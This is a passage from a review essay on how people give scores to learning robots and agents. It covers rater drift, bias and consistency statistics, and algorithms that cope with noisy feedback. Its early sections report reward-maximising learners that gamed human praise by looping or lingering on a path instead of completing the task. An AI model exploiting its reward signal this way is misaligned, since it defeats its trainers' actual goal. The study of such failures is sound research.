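People might stop rewarding the loop once the dog had learned the task, so the second experiment had 37 people teach one dog over eight short "days". The dog was programmed to improve regardless of the feedback, and on the last day it walked the loop. Praise for correct moves had declined by then, but the loop still earned an average of 0.67 points. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the loop earned 0.19 points, not significantly different from zero, but correct moves still earned clearly positive scores.

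The decline in praise fits the idea that people score improvement, but praise would have shrunk to nearly nothing after a week of perfect behaviour if they scored only the advantage. If they scored only correctness, it would not have declined at all, unless they lost interest. Most plausibly, people score a mixture of the two, and the harsh scores for unchanged "alright" dogs also suggest this.

The participants also judged the dog's ability and progress after each day. Their judgements of ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, but their judgements of improvement were much less accurate, at 0.44. A rater can therefore judge a robot's current behaviour well and still misjudge how much it has improved.

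### Teaching learners that want rewards

The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used algorithms that really learned from the feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward. The other two inferred which policy the teacher had in mind, using Bayes' rule:

P(target policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target policy) · P(target policy)

If such a learner thinks that left and right are equally likely to be correct, and that a teacher praises the correct move four times as often as the wrong one, one word of praise for going left raises the probability that left is correct to 80 percent. A second raises it to 94 percent. The learner has no reason to go in circles to collect more praise, because it treats praise only as evidence of which move is correct.

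People taught both of these learners the whole task, but they generally failed with the reward maximisers, which learned to stay on the path and then kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. The task was not too hard for the reward maximisers, since simulated teachers who gave well-chosen incentives eventually taught it to all six algorithms, some faster than others. Algorithms that were better at finding the largest reward tended to be harder for people to teach.

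The teachers hardly adapted. They did not cut back praise for correct moves any further when the learner was exploiting it, and in one experiment they gave more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead. This did not change when the learner followed its current policy without random moves, or when a four-year-old boy replaced the dog.

Knox and Stone's maze experiment had slightly different results, since most people criticised far-sighted robots more than they praised them. But half of the mostly critical raters still created positive circuits, so both studies suggest that people struggle to design good incentives on the spot. Ho, Cushman and colleagues never told participants that the learner was a robot, and participants had only ten short days to work out what was going wrong, so practice or instruction might help.

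### Learners that take the teacher's aim into account

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that treating feedback as information is also the better way to learn. For example, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences would have no reason to keep writing them after the mentor stopped reading his work if he only wanted praise, but he would carry on if he took the praise as information about good writing. The same applies to a robot when its rater stops giving feedback.

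Raters who want to teach may therefore choose a score for its effect on the learner, and a high score for a mediocre move can mean "keep going in this direction". Such a rater is cooperating with the learner, unlike one who distorts her scores to get her own way. A learner designed to treat scores as teaching can learn more from them. COACH does this in a limited way, by assuming that she scores moves relative to the current policy. The Bayesian learners assume that she compares moves with a fixed target, so they would misinterpret praise for a move that is wrong but an improvement.

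*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) tested the benefit of modelling a teacher's aim when the teacher gives demonstrations. Artificial tutors chose demonstrations to be informative, and artificial learners took this into account. Together they did substantially better than standard learning from demonstrations. This supports modelling the teacher's aim, but the artificial tutors followed the strategy the learners expected, and people may not.

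The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* applies the lesson of COACH beyond human feedback. It argues that any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### Raters respond to what they think the robot has learned

A rater cannot see the robot's policy, so her standard depends on what she believes about it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants could push the arm to correct it. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half of the participants and 25 percent for the other half.

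People were stricter with the better robot, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and intervene later. They made unnecessary corrections in 9.8 percent of the better robot's trials that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 percent of the worse robot's. They missed 2.8 percent of the necessary corrections with the better robot and 11.3 percent with the worse one. They also stepped in earlier with the better robot, except when its movements made it hard to tell where it was going. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more from a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

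These percentages come from physical corrections, so they don't measure how people give scores, but the result points in the same direction as the dog experiment. The result also means that silence is ambiguous. COACH makes no change when the rater gives no feedback, which is safer than treating silence as approval.

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) studied what people notice before they decide how to teach a robot. Thirty-four people watched videos of two simulated robots early, midway and late in training, and described how they would help. Some comments compared the robot with its own past, noting for example that its aim had "improved a lot". Other comments judged it by the task, as when one said it failed "to even touch the box". Some people chose to leave the robot alone to avoid disturbing what it had learned. The participants gave no scores and could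 not affect the robots, so the study shows that people use both standards but not how much each contributes to a score.

People can also be wrong about the robot's learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots, including some in which the robot did not learn at all. Scripted movements and glances made teachers think the robot was responding, and the teachers exaggerated their demonstrations or changed their timing to suit it. A robot can also learn without showing it, because a small change in its policy may not yet alter its visible behavior. Feedback relative to the robot's apparent policy then differs from the true advantage, and COACH's guarantee no longer applies.

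One remedy is to show the teacher what the robot has learned. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle by choosing example tokens and stating what each set of examples should teach. A language model compared these intentions with the concepts the robot had learned. People who received feedback on the differences taught better than those who heard only about the robot's performance or got no feedback. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes that the robot estimate what its teacher believes about it and express how confident it is, so that the teacher can correct her beliefs about what it knows.

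## How consistent and how biased are human scores?

A rater's standards can change even when the robot stays the same. To measure this, Yu and colleagues had each of the 90 online workers judge 100 clips of the button-pressing arm, taken from six runs, and then judge the same clips again in the same order without being told. Three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. The workers had first watched a person press the button, so they knew the goal but had no earlier robot to compare the arm with. Scoring from 0 to 10 took barely longer than choosing "good" or "bad", with average sessions of 29 minutes and 56 seconds and 29 minutes and 22 seconds, respectively.

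### How often people agree with themselves

When people rated the same clip twice, those giving binary ratings repeated their rating in 76.3 percent of cases, while those using the 0-to-10 scale repeated their exact score in only 25.2 percent. Agreement on the 0-to-10 scale rises to 58.2 percent if scores within one point count as a match, and to 77.7 percent if scores within two points do. The 25.2 and 58.2 percent figures are significantly lower than the binary one (p < 0.0001), but the 77.7 percent figure is not significantly different from it (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference disappears when small mismatches count as agreement.

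But a wide enough tolerance closes any gap, since any two scores on an eleven-value scale are within ten points of each other. So the figures should be compared with what guessing would produce. Someone who picks at random between two answers repeats their choice half the time. On the eleven-value scale, 11 of the 121 possible pairs of first and second scores match exactly, 31 are within one point and 49 are within two. The last column of the table shows how far people got from the guessing rate towards perfect agreement.

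| Feedback | Observed agreement | Agreement from guessing | Share of the distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

On this measure, scores within two points look more consistent than binary verdicts. However, the calculation assumes that a guesser uses all the numbers equally often, and real people favour some numbers. Somebody who clicks at random on the numbers from 4 to 8 lands within two points of her earlier score 76 percent of the time, nearly the figure in the study. Similarly, a binary rater who calls a random 90 percent of clips good agrees with herself 82 percent of the time. A fair comparison would calculate each rater's guessing rate from the answers she gave.

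A p-value of 0.775 also doesn't prove that the two formats are equally consistent. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance which difference is too small to matter, say five percentage points, and then find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The observed difference is 1.4 points in favour of scores. Assuming, for illustration, that people's agreement rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent interval with 45 people in each group would run from about −5 to 8 points, which extends beyond the five-point margin.

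In the data, more than half of repeated scores are within one point of the first score, but 22 percent differ by three points or more, which is enough to change a move's rating from mediocre to good.

People can be far more consistent when the question has a clear answer. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of robots that steer an endoscope, an outside evaluator judged 546 videos, and every verdict matched the outcome recorded live. Three raters also timed the successful runs in two sets of trials. Their agreement was 0.994 in one set and 0.956 in the other, on an index where 1 means identical timings. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but judging whether a robot succeeded is plainly easier than rating one of its moves from 0 to 10.

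### Drift between the first and second viewing

Between the two viewings, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average rating by more than 0.5 points on the scale or the share of clips they called good by more than five percentage points. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter.

Some of these changes are noise. On average, the binary raters changed their scores for 24 of the 100 clips. If each change were equally likely to go either way, about 14 of the 45 raters would still cross the threshold. In fact 33 did, so most of the drift among binary raters is probably real. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

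When each person's ratings were tested separately, 27 of the 45 people who used the scale gave significantly different feedback the second time, compared with 15 of the 45 binary raters. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that scores are more sensitive to changes in a person's feedback. A rater who becomes slightly more generous may raise dozens of scores by one point while changing only a few binary ratings from bad to good. The scale makes this drift easier to detect, but it also has more effect on a learner that treats the scores as exact.

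### Lenient and severe raters

Yu and colleagues also compared each worker with the 44 others in the same group. A typical binary rater's feedback differed significantly from that of 26 others (58 percent), while a typical scale rater's differed significantly from that of 37 (84 percent).

The test behind the 84 percent figure mainly detects differences in the overall level of feedback. If one rater always scores two points higher than another, the test detects a difference even though the two rank every clip identically. Much of the 84 percent may therefore be miscalibration, a difference in how people use the same scale, rather than disagreement about what the arm did well. Longer scales also make small differences easier to detect.

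Human reviewers can differ in leniency even when they score against written criteria. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 interviews that an AI agent conducted by voice and video and that human reviewers scored against such criteria. Two reviewers who judged the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. That difference is larger than the agent's estimated improvement between March and August 2026, which was 0.53 standard deviations after correcting for differences between reviewers. A change in who did the reviewing had flattened the trend in the uncorrected scores.

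Leniency is a trait of one rater compared with another. Positivity bias, which raters in general share, adds to it.

### Do scores carry the information a learner needs?

Noisy scores can still be useful if they rise and fall with the quantity that the learning algorithm takes them for. Yu and colleagues tested three such quantities for each move of the arm:

- its advantage, which COACH assumes
- its action value divided by the sum of the values of all the actions in that state, which they used for TAMER
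- its rank among the available actions, which they used for policy shaping, a method that treats feedback as evidence about which action is right.

Scores and binary feedback did not differ significantly in how closely each person's feedback matched the order of the moves on any of the three quantities (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75).

The researchers expected scores to do worse than binary ratings, but they found no sign of that. Scores weren't measurably better either, although a longer scale leaves more room to do well. A rater with two answers cannot reproduce a fine ordering, so even a perfect binary rater who calls half of the moves good would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.87 with a quantity that takes many values. A perfect rater with a long scale could get closer to 1. Because the tests compare the two formats with each other, they cannot show whether people score a move's value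 or its advantage.

Yu and colleagues still see promise in scores, because models trained on scores cleaned by a filter called STEADY did better than models trained on binary feedback.

### When a score is an instruction

Sophie's teachers often violated the assumption made so far that a score at least refers to something the robot has done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) and *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) examined whether the rewards people give are compatible with the reward signal of standard reinforcement learning.

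The 18 people who taught Sophie to bake a cake could click on an object to attach their feedback to it. The instructions described all messages as feedback, and the learning algorithm ignored which object they had chosen. For eight people, fewer than half of these object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 also rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it stood on the shelf in front of her. The recipe never calls for leaving them there, so the researchers took these rewards to mean "use this next".

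Sophie's algorithm credited such a reward to what she had just done. With her step size of 0.3, a reward of 1 meant for the bowl would raise the value of an unrelated previous action from 0 to 0.3. Some participants said afterwards they had not understood what the object rewards meant to her, so part of this behaviour may have been experimentation. But others said they were trying to point out the next object.

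The teachers also changed their methods as they learned about the learner. Many tried the object rewards early on, noticed that these had no special effect, and stopped using them. Ordinary rewards became more frequent, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the task. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 over the whole session. By the third quarter, many people gave about one reward for every action. In interviews, participants said they had realised at some point that their feedback was working, even though Sophie showed no immediate reaction. This timing is unfortunate for Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

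Part of the positivity bias may have a similar cause. Almost 70 percent of the rewards were positive, and most people already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned much. Some believed she would learn better from encouragement. Alternatively, since Sophie did not visibly react to criticism, people may have concluded she was ignoring it.

Thomaz and Breazeal ran follow-up studies with 200 people. Sophie learned better when non-experts had a separate way to point her to an object. In another version, she looked at the objects she was considering before she acted, and people then gave less guidance when she had few options and more when she had many. The teachers in these studies changed their feedback in ways that helped the learner. Such changes become error when the algorithm has only one channel for guidance, encouragement and judgement and treats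 them all as judgement.

### Two sensible ways to give partial credit

Raters who agree on the goal, pay attention and score consistently can still teach a robot different things. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Stretch, a mobile robot that played the card game Set.

Each card in Set has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. Each board had 12 cards, and only one of the 220 possible three-card selections was a set. The robot made several scripted mistakes on each board before finding the set, and a person scored each selection from 1 to 10 after the robot made it.

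Suppose the robot picks two cards from the correct set and one wrong card, and the three cards satisfy the rule for only one feature. A rater who counts correct cards might give a 7, while one who counts correct features might give a 3. Both scores are defensible, since the first measures how close the robot is to this board's solution and the second how well it follows the rules of the game.

The 36 participants differed in what they based their scores on. For each person, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the scores from the number of correct cards and the number of correct features. On average, it explained 84 percent of the variation in a person's scores. Both counts had a significant effect for 20 people, only the card count did for nine, and only the feature count did for seven. Nobody treated all mistakes alike. Correct selections received an average score of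 9.87, and mistakes received 4.20.

The researchers then used each person's formula to score ten million simulated boards, reduced to eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the correct set 62.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 3.2 percent for the worst network to 100 percent for the best. Guessing would succeed 1.8 percent of the time. The formulas contained no random error, so inconsistency cannot explain this spread.

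One possible explanation is that some scores are harder to predict from the network's input. The network can compute the number of correct features from the three selected cards alone, but it has to solve the whole board first to compute the number of correct cards.

Accuracy did not differ significantly with participants' knowledge of machine learning (p = 0.13) or AI (p = 0.25), or with their experience of the game (p = 0.27). The study therefore gives no clear evidence that experts choose the better strategy, though with 36 people it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The formulas also come from only 34 scores per person, and the robot did not learn during the sessions. Set is a puzzle rather than a physical skill, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But raters face the same choice when they give partial credit in many robot tasks. If the arm approaches the button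 smoothly but misses by a centimetre, one rater may base the score on the approach and another on the final distance.

### Late reactions

People need time to react to an action before they score it, but most of the available measurements of this delay come from other tasks. In their 2009 work on TAMER, Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, based on laboratory studies of how fast people find things in a visual search. For mountain car, they assumed delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The car chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so each score could refer to any of three or four actions.

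In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), thirteen people tensed or relaxed their forearm to follow the moving elbow of a simulated humanoid robot. In one condition, they also rewarded or punished the robot by keyboard. Their muscle signals lagged about 0.66 seconds behind the robot. This is the time they took to copy a movement, and judging one may take longer.

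In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), most people who labelled an agent's actions in a computer game said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per action to label them all correctly. Of those who had 1.5 seconds, 64 percent expected to be less accurate with one second. These are people's own estimates of their accuracy, but they suggest that people can't score every action of a robot that acts several times a second.

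In simulations for *DQN-TAMER* (2018), feedback could make learning worse than no feedback if the algorithm treated late scores as immediate. An algorithm that allowed for delay succeeded even when it assumed the wrong delay. But *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a small change to the assumed delays had a large effect on performance. How much error an algorithm can tolerate probably depends on the algorithm and the task. Zhang and colleagues note that studies also report different delays, so no single figure would suit every robot.

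### Fewer scores, and silence

Many raters give less feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people trained TAMER agents under four sets of instructions. In all four, the number of time steps with feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply. Sophie's trainers did the opposite, at least for the first three quarters of training. This may be because a TAMER agent improves quickly, so its trainer soon has little left to correct, whereas Sophie took a long time to show any progress.

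A drop in feedback is poor evidence of fatigue. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, most people stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not make the agent any better. Tired people might also keep clicking but pay less attention, and a count of scores would not show this. In the button study, every clip required an answer, and half an hour of clips may well have tired people, but there is no way to separate tiredness from the other causes of drift in that study.

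Like COACH, TAMER makes no update when it receives no score, because the trainer may have stopped watching or may be satisfied and have quit. But silence can also be a judgement. Loftin and colleagues, cited by Georgiou and colleagues, distinguished trainers by how much they concentrate on reward or punishment. If a trainer only punishes mistakes, her silence means that the robot is doing fine, whereas if she only rewards successes, it means that the robot is not doing well.

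Mathewson and Pilarski found another reason for silence. Their participants gave noticeably less feedback while the robot's elbow was moving than after it had stopped. Treating silence as disapproval would therefore make it look as if people disliked movement. The participants also seemed to fall into two groups. Some gave more than 400 signals in a run of about five minutes and others gave far fewer, so a pause from someone who rates rarely is less informative than the same pause from someone who rates often. The study had only 13 participants, so the division into two groups is tentative.

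### Judging against whatever came before

Research on rating scales has long described two effects of context. In anchoring, an early example pulls later judgements towards it. In the contrast effect, an example pushes the next judgement away from it, so an average performance looks good after a bad one.

Eggers and colleagues found evidence of contrast with a real robot in a pilot study that compared a cute face with a plain one. Participants gave the robot they saw first an average overall rating of 3.86 and the second one 3.35, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Cuteness ratings differed more between the two robots when each was seen second, as contrast would predict. The cute robot averaged 3.71 when seen first and 4.29 when seen after the plain one, while the plain robot averaged 3.14 when seen first and 2.43 when seen after the cute one. The researchers suspect that people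 used the first robot as a baseline. Each cuteness average comes from only seven people, so these differences are rough estimates.

People are sometimes aware that they are scoring relative to what came before. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019), a study of an agent that generates sounds, one participant distinguished between disliking a sound compared with the previous one and not liking it at all, a difference that a single negative score cannot express.

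Yu and colleagues showed the clips in the same order both times, so the button study could not have revealed contrast. If a clumsy move made the next clip look better, it did so in both sessions, and the two inflated scores counted as agreement. The measured self-agreement may therefore overstate how consistently people would score the same clips in a different order.

### Avoiding the extremes, and the halo effect

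Central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, is a familiar problem in research on questionnaires and staff appraisals. The evidence from robots is indirect but rather reassuring. In the card game, Georgiou and colleagues found that people gave nearly all correct selections the top score and used an average of 7.3 of the ten numbers. Most workers in the button study had averages near the middle of their scale, but half of the runs were failures, so unbiased scoring could produce the same averages. Central tendency may be stronger when no move is clearly right or wrong.

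In the halo effect, which psychologists first described in ratings of people, one striking quality influences judgements of everything else. The comparison of cute and plain faces tested something similar, but the result was not significant. On the second day of the study, the arm's gripper broke, and Eggers and colleagues had no time to record new clips. People who saw the broken gripper liked the robot less overall, but their balance of praise and criticism for the two faces followed a similar pattern. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Because robots that look competent often are, a halo effect would also be hard to separate from fair judgement.

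### Shifting standards

Knox and Stone conjectured in 2009, without testing it, that trainers raise their standards as the robot improves. The dog experiment later supported the idea. In the button study, standards also changed when the robot did not improve at all, and they became more generous about twice as often as they became stricter, so rising expectations cannot be the whole explanation.

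The same instability appears in expert judgement outside robotics. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated research ideas on several occasions. Each time, the same human-written idea appeared among new AI-generated ones. Their ratings of the repeated idea's overall quality agreed only moderately over time, at 0.586 on an index where 1 means identical ratings (95 percent interval 0.348 to 0.759). The scientists' expertise, the time of day, the gap between ratings and the idea's position in the session did not significantly explain the changes. The AI-generated ideas seen in between may have shifted the scientists' baseline, but the study was not designed to test this.

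If a rater's standards drift while a robot is learning, a rising score could mean that the robot has improved or that the rater has become more generous. Having the rater score the same clip again later distinguishes the two, because any change in that clip's score must come from the rater.

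## How can a learner cope with one inconsistent rater?

A rater gives three clips scores of 3, 5 and 8. In a second session, she gives the same clips 5, 7 and 9, so the change comes from her scoring. Averaging the raw scores gives 4, 6 and 8.5, which still puts the clips in the right order. But if she scores each clip only once, with the worst one in the second session and the middle one in the first, both get a 5. The learner then treats them as equally good, although their scores match only because her scoring drifted.

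Ranking the clips within each session solves this, because the ranks are 1, 2 and 3 both times. But ranks discard the absolute level of the scores. Three failures with scores of 0, 1 and 2 would get the same ranks, so the ranks would not show whether the robot had improved between sessions. Subtracting each session's average score keeps the distances between clips but also discards the level.

Every remedy must assume that the rater's errors leave some information in the ratings intact, such as the border between good and bad scores or the order of scores given close together. A remedy fails if its assumption is wrong.

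### Finding the border between good and bad

Yu and colleagues tested their filter, STEADY, on the button-pressing scores. They designed it for learning algorithms that expect positive and negative feedback. It assumes that a rater's scores form two groups, one for behaviour she likes and one for behaviour she dislikes.

1. The algorithm splits the first 20 scores at their average. Scores above it form the positive group and the rest form the negative group.
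2. It tries adding each new score to either group and chooses the option that leaves the two groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores in one group would have to move to match the other group.
3. It computes a confidence weight for the score. The learner receives the weight as a positive or negative number in place of the raw score.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the algorithm moves extreme scores between the groups to reduce their overlap.

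Suppose the positive group is 7, 8 and 9, the negative group is 2, 3 and 4, and the rater gives a 6. When one group lies entirely above the other, the distance between them is the difference between their averages. Adding the 6 to the positive group gives 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, and adding it to the negative group gives 8 − 3.75 = 4.25. The 6 counts as positive because that puts the groups farther apart. For a generous rater whose groups are 9, 10, 10 and 5, 6, 7, the same 6 counts as negative.

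The rule favours the larger group, because one more score barely moves its average. With 30 positive scores averaging 8 and three negative scores averaging 3, a new score of 4 counts as positive. This could cause trouble once a robot has improved and most of its scores are high.

The confidence weight starts at 1. The algorithm adds the share of the score's group that lies between the two groups' averages if the score is farther from the other group than its own group's average is, and subtracts that share if the score is closer. It then adds the share of the group between its average and the score. With two symmetrical, well-separated groups, an extreme score gets a weight of almost 2, and a score just on the near side of its group's average gets about 0.5. But a score at the edge nearest the other group gets about 1, so the published formula gives some of the most doubtful scores more weight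 than clearer ones.

To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues trained 45 TAMER agents on each version of the feedback, one agent per rater, and ran each agent ten times on the real arm. Returns could range from −50 to 14. The average return with STEADY was higher than with every alternative:

| Feedback given to TAMER | STEADY's advantage in average return |
|---|---|
| Binary feedback | 4.22 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
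| Scores split into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
| Scores split at the average of a 20-score window | 6.07 |

All four differences were significant. The moving average did worst, although it is the most direct remedy for drift. It may have adapted to the robot's performance as well as to the rater's drift, since a mediocre move looks good after a series of bad ones.

STEADY offers little protection against drift, because old scores stay in both groups. If it started from the first session in the opening example, it would count the middle clip as bad when the rater gave it a 5 and as good when she gave it a 7. Its main benefit probably comes from fitting the border and the weights to each rater, but Yu and colleagues did not test these two parts separately.

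The evidence also comes from a single task and a TAMER learner trained on scores that people had already given. The raters never saw the robot respond to their feedback, so the experiment didn't test how STEADY works when the robot's behaviour and the rater's standards change together.

### Turning scores into soft comparisons

A learner can also use scores only to decide which of two trajectories is better. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* fits a reward model to such comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner can compare each new trajectory with every earlier one, so 300 scores yield 44,850 possible pairs.

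An ordinary label would tell the model that the trajectory with the higher score is certainly better. This method uses a soft label, a probability that depends on the difference between the scores:

label = 1 − α/2, where α = 1/(difference + 2)²

Scores of 3 and 8 give a label of 0.99, and scores of 5 and 5.5 give 0.92. The paper describes the label as approaching 0.5 for similar scores, but under this formula the label for the higher-scored trajectory never falls below 0.875. That is too high for small differences, because in the button study, people who scored the same clip twice gave scores more than one point apart in about 42 percent of cases.

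The researchers tested the method with a simulated rater who scored true returns from 0 to 10 with random errors. Soft labels worked better than hard labels or a fixed amount of softening for a simulated runner and a button-pressing arm when the errors had a variance of 0.4. At a variance of 0.8, soft labels were still best for the arm but no better than hard labels for the runner. Each result comes from only three training runs.

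Even the noisier simulated rater was far more consistent than the people in the button study. If it scored a trajectory twice, the two scores would differ by three points or more only about 2 or 3 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the real raters, who scored single moves. The simulated rater also never drifted. Drift is a particular problem here because the method compares scores from throughout training. If the rater in the opening example had become three points more generous by the second session, the worst clip in that session would have scored higher than the middle clip in the first.

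### Comparing only scores given close together

Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, assumes that a rater's standards hold steady for about five seconds. It takes ten consecutive scores at a time and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, it labels the moments as equally good. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.30 and 0.36 therefore count as a tie, and 0.60 ranks above both.

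To justify the short window, Ji and Chen looked for similar moments at least 100 time steps apart and found that the same person often scored them very differently. Random errors alone would produce the same pattern, so these examples are weak evidence of drift. But they do show that a model fitted directly to the scores would be trained on contradictory data.

The converted scores train a reward model that provides feedback after the rater leaves. Ji and Chen used feedback from the 50 people in the GUIDE study and continued training for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. They also looked separately at the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, whose feedback had worked better in the original study.

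With feedback from these 15 people, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE, which regresses directly on the scores, in all three games. Removing either the short window or the ties made Pref-GUIDE worse. With feedback from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing nearby scores can remove slow drift, but it can't make an inattentive rater's scores informative.

A second version also uses the other raters' models. Each of the 50 reward models compares every pair of moments, and their averaged votes become a soft label. This version did best with both groups and beat hand-designed rewards in the two maze games. Using only the majority's choice, without the strength of agreement, gave worse results. In bowling, though not in the mazes, training one model on everybody's comparisons worked better than voting. Voting reduces one person's errors only if others have already rated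 the same kind of behaviour.

Ji and Chen used the same window and threshold for everyone. They suggest fitting both to each person during a short warm-up, because some people's standards may change faster than others'.

### Assuming that the rater is right 80 percent of the time

A learner can instead model the rater's mistakes explicitly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat feedback as a statement that an action was right or wrong, and assume that each statement is correct with a fixed probability, C. Their algorithm, Advise, subtracts the number of "wrong" labels for an action from the number of "right" ones. If the difference is Δ, then

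P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, two "right" labels give a probability of 94 percent and three give 98 percent. One "right" label and one "wrong" label cancel out. With C = 0.5, the rater is guessing, and the probability stays at 50 percent however many labels she gives.

The robot also learns from a task reward, which gives it a second estimate of the best action. Advise multiplies the two estimates and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the arm can go forward or down, and forward has a 30 percent chance of being better based on the robot's own experience. The rater has called forward "right" twice, which puts the chance at 94 percent based on the ratings. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for forward and 0.7 × 0.06 for down, so the arm goes forward 87 percent of the time.

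*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task reward, and policy shaping as guidance given alongside it. When feedback is noisy, a robot with a task reward can eventually discover that the rater was wrong, but a TAMER agent has no other signal to check her ratings against.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated raters in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise beat three methods that convert feedback into numerical rewards. When the rater commented on half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, Advise did best in Frogger, but one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man. That method needs a reward of the right size, which depends on the rater's accuracy. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 for a "right" label sped up learning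 when 80 percent of labels were correct and badly slowed it when only 55 percent were.

Advise needs binary labels, so a score from 0 to 10 must first be converted with something like STEADY's split. Advise's formula then treats a barely positive score the same as a perfect one.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the algorithm with 26 people, who judged recorded Pac-Man moves. The researchers set C to 0.7. Over 1,000 games, agents averaged 462 points on one board with human feedback, 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On a harder board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354.

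People probably did better because the simulated teacher's feedback was based on only one winning strategy and marked moves from any other strategy as wrong. A "perfect" simulated rater can therefore be a worse teacher than an inconsistent person, and results with simulated errors don't always show how well feedback from people will work.

### What happens if the assumed accuracy is wrong?

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. The simulated rater was right 80 percent of the time. When the algorithm assumed 55 percent, it learned barely faster than it did without feedback. When it assumed 100 percent, it learned faster than with the correct value in both games. The researchers therefore recommend overestimating C slightly, but warn that overestimating can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

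The danger is greater with a less accurate rater. If she is right 60 percent of the time, two "right" labels should make the robot 69 percent sure, but it will be 99 percent sure if it assumes she is right 90 percent of the time.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, found that wrongly fixing a rater's assumed accuracy at 0.8 could severely harm learning in Pac-Man. If a rater is right only 20 percent of the time, most of her labels push the robot towards the wrong move. But with the correct value of 0.2, the robot can reverse her labels, making them as useful as those of a rater who is right 80 percent of the time.

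Their algorithm estimates C during training. It uses the robot's current beliefs about which actions are right to check the rater, then uses the new estimate of C to update those beliefs, and repeats. For one action, the estimate is

C = (P(right) × number of "right" labels + P(wrong) × number of "wrong" labels) / all labels

If an action has six "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, and the robot is 90 percent sure the action is right, then C = (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2)/8 = 0.70. The algorithm averages these estimates over the situations the robot meets. In tests with eight simulated raters whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged to the true values.

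This works because the robot also has a task reward. Without one, it could not tell a rater who is usually right from one who is usually wrong, since reversing all the labels would explain the data equally well. The estimate is least reliable early in training, when the robot has learned little about the task and the ratings would help most.

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) also learned from feedback with up to 40 percent noise in three test domains and significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with.

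### Learning what silence means

Cederborg and colleagues found that people gave no feedback on 30 percent of moves. Advise ignores these moves, although silence is informative when a rater mostly praises or mostly punishes. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model of these habits called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). It has three parameters:

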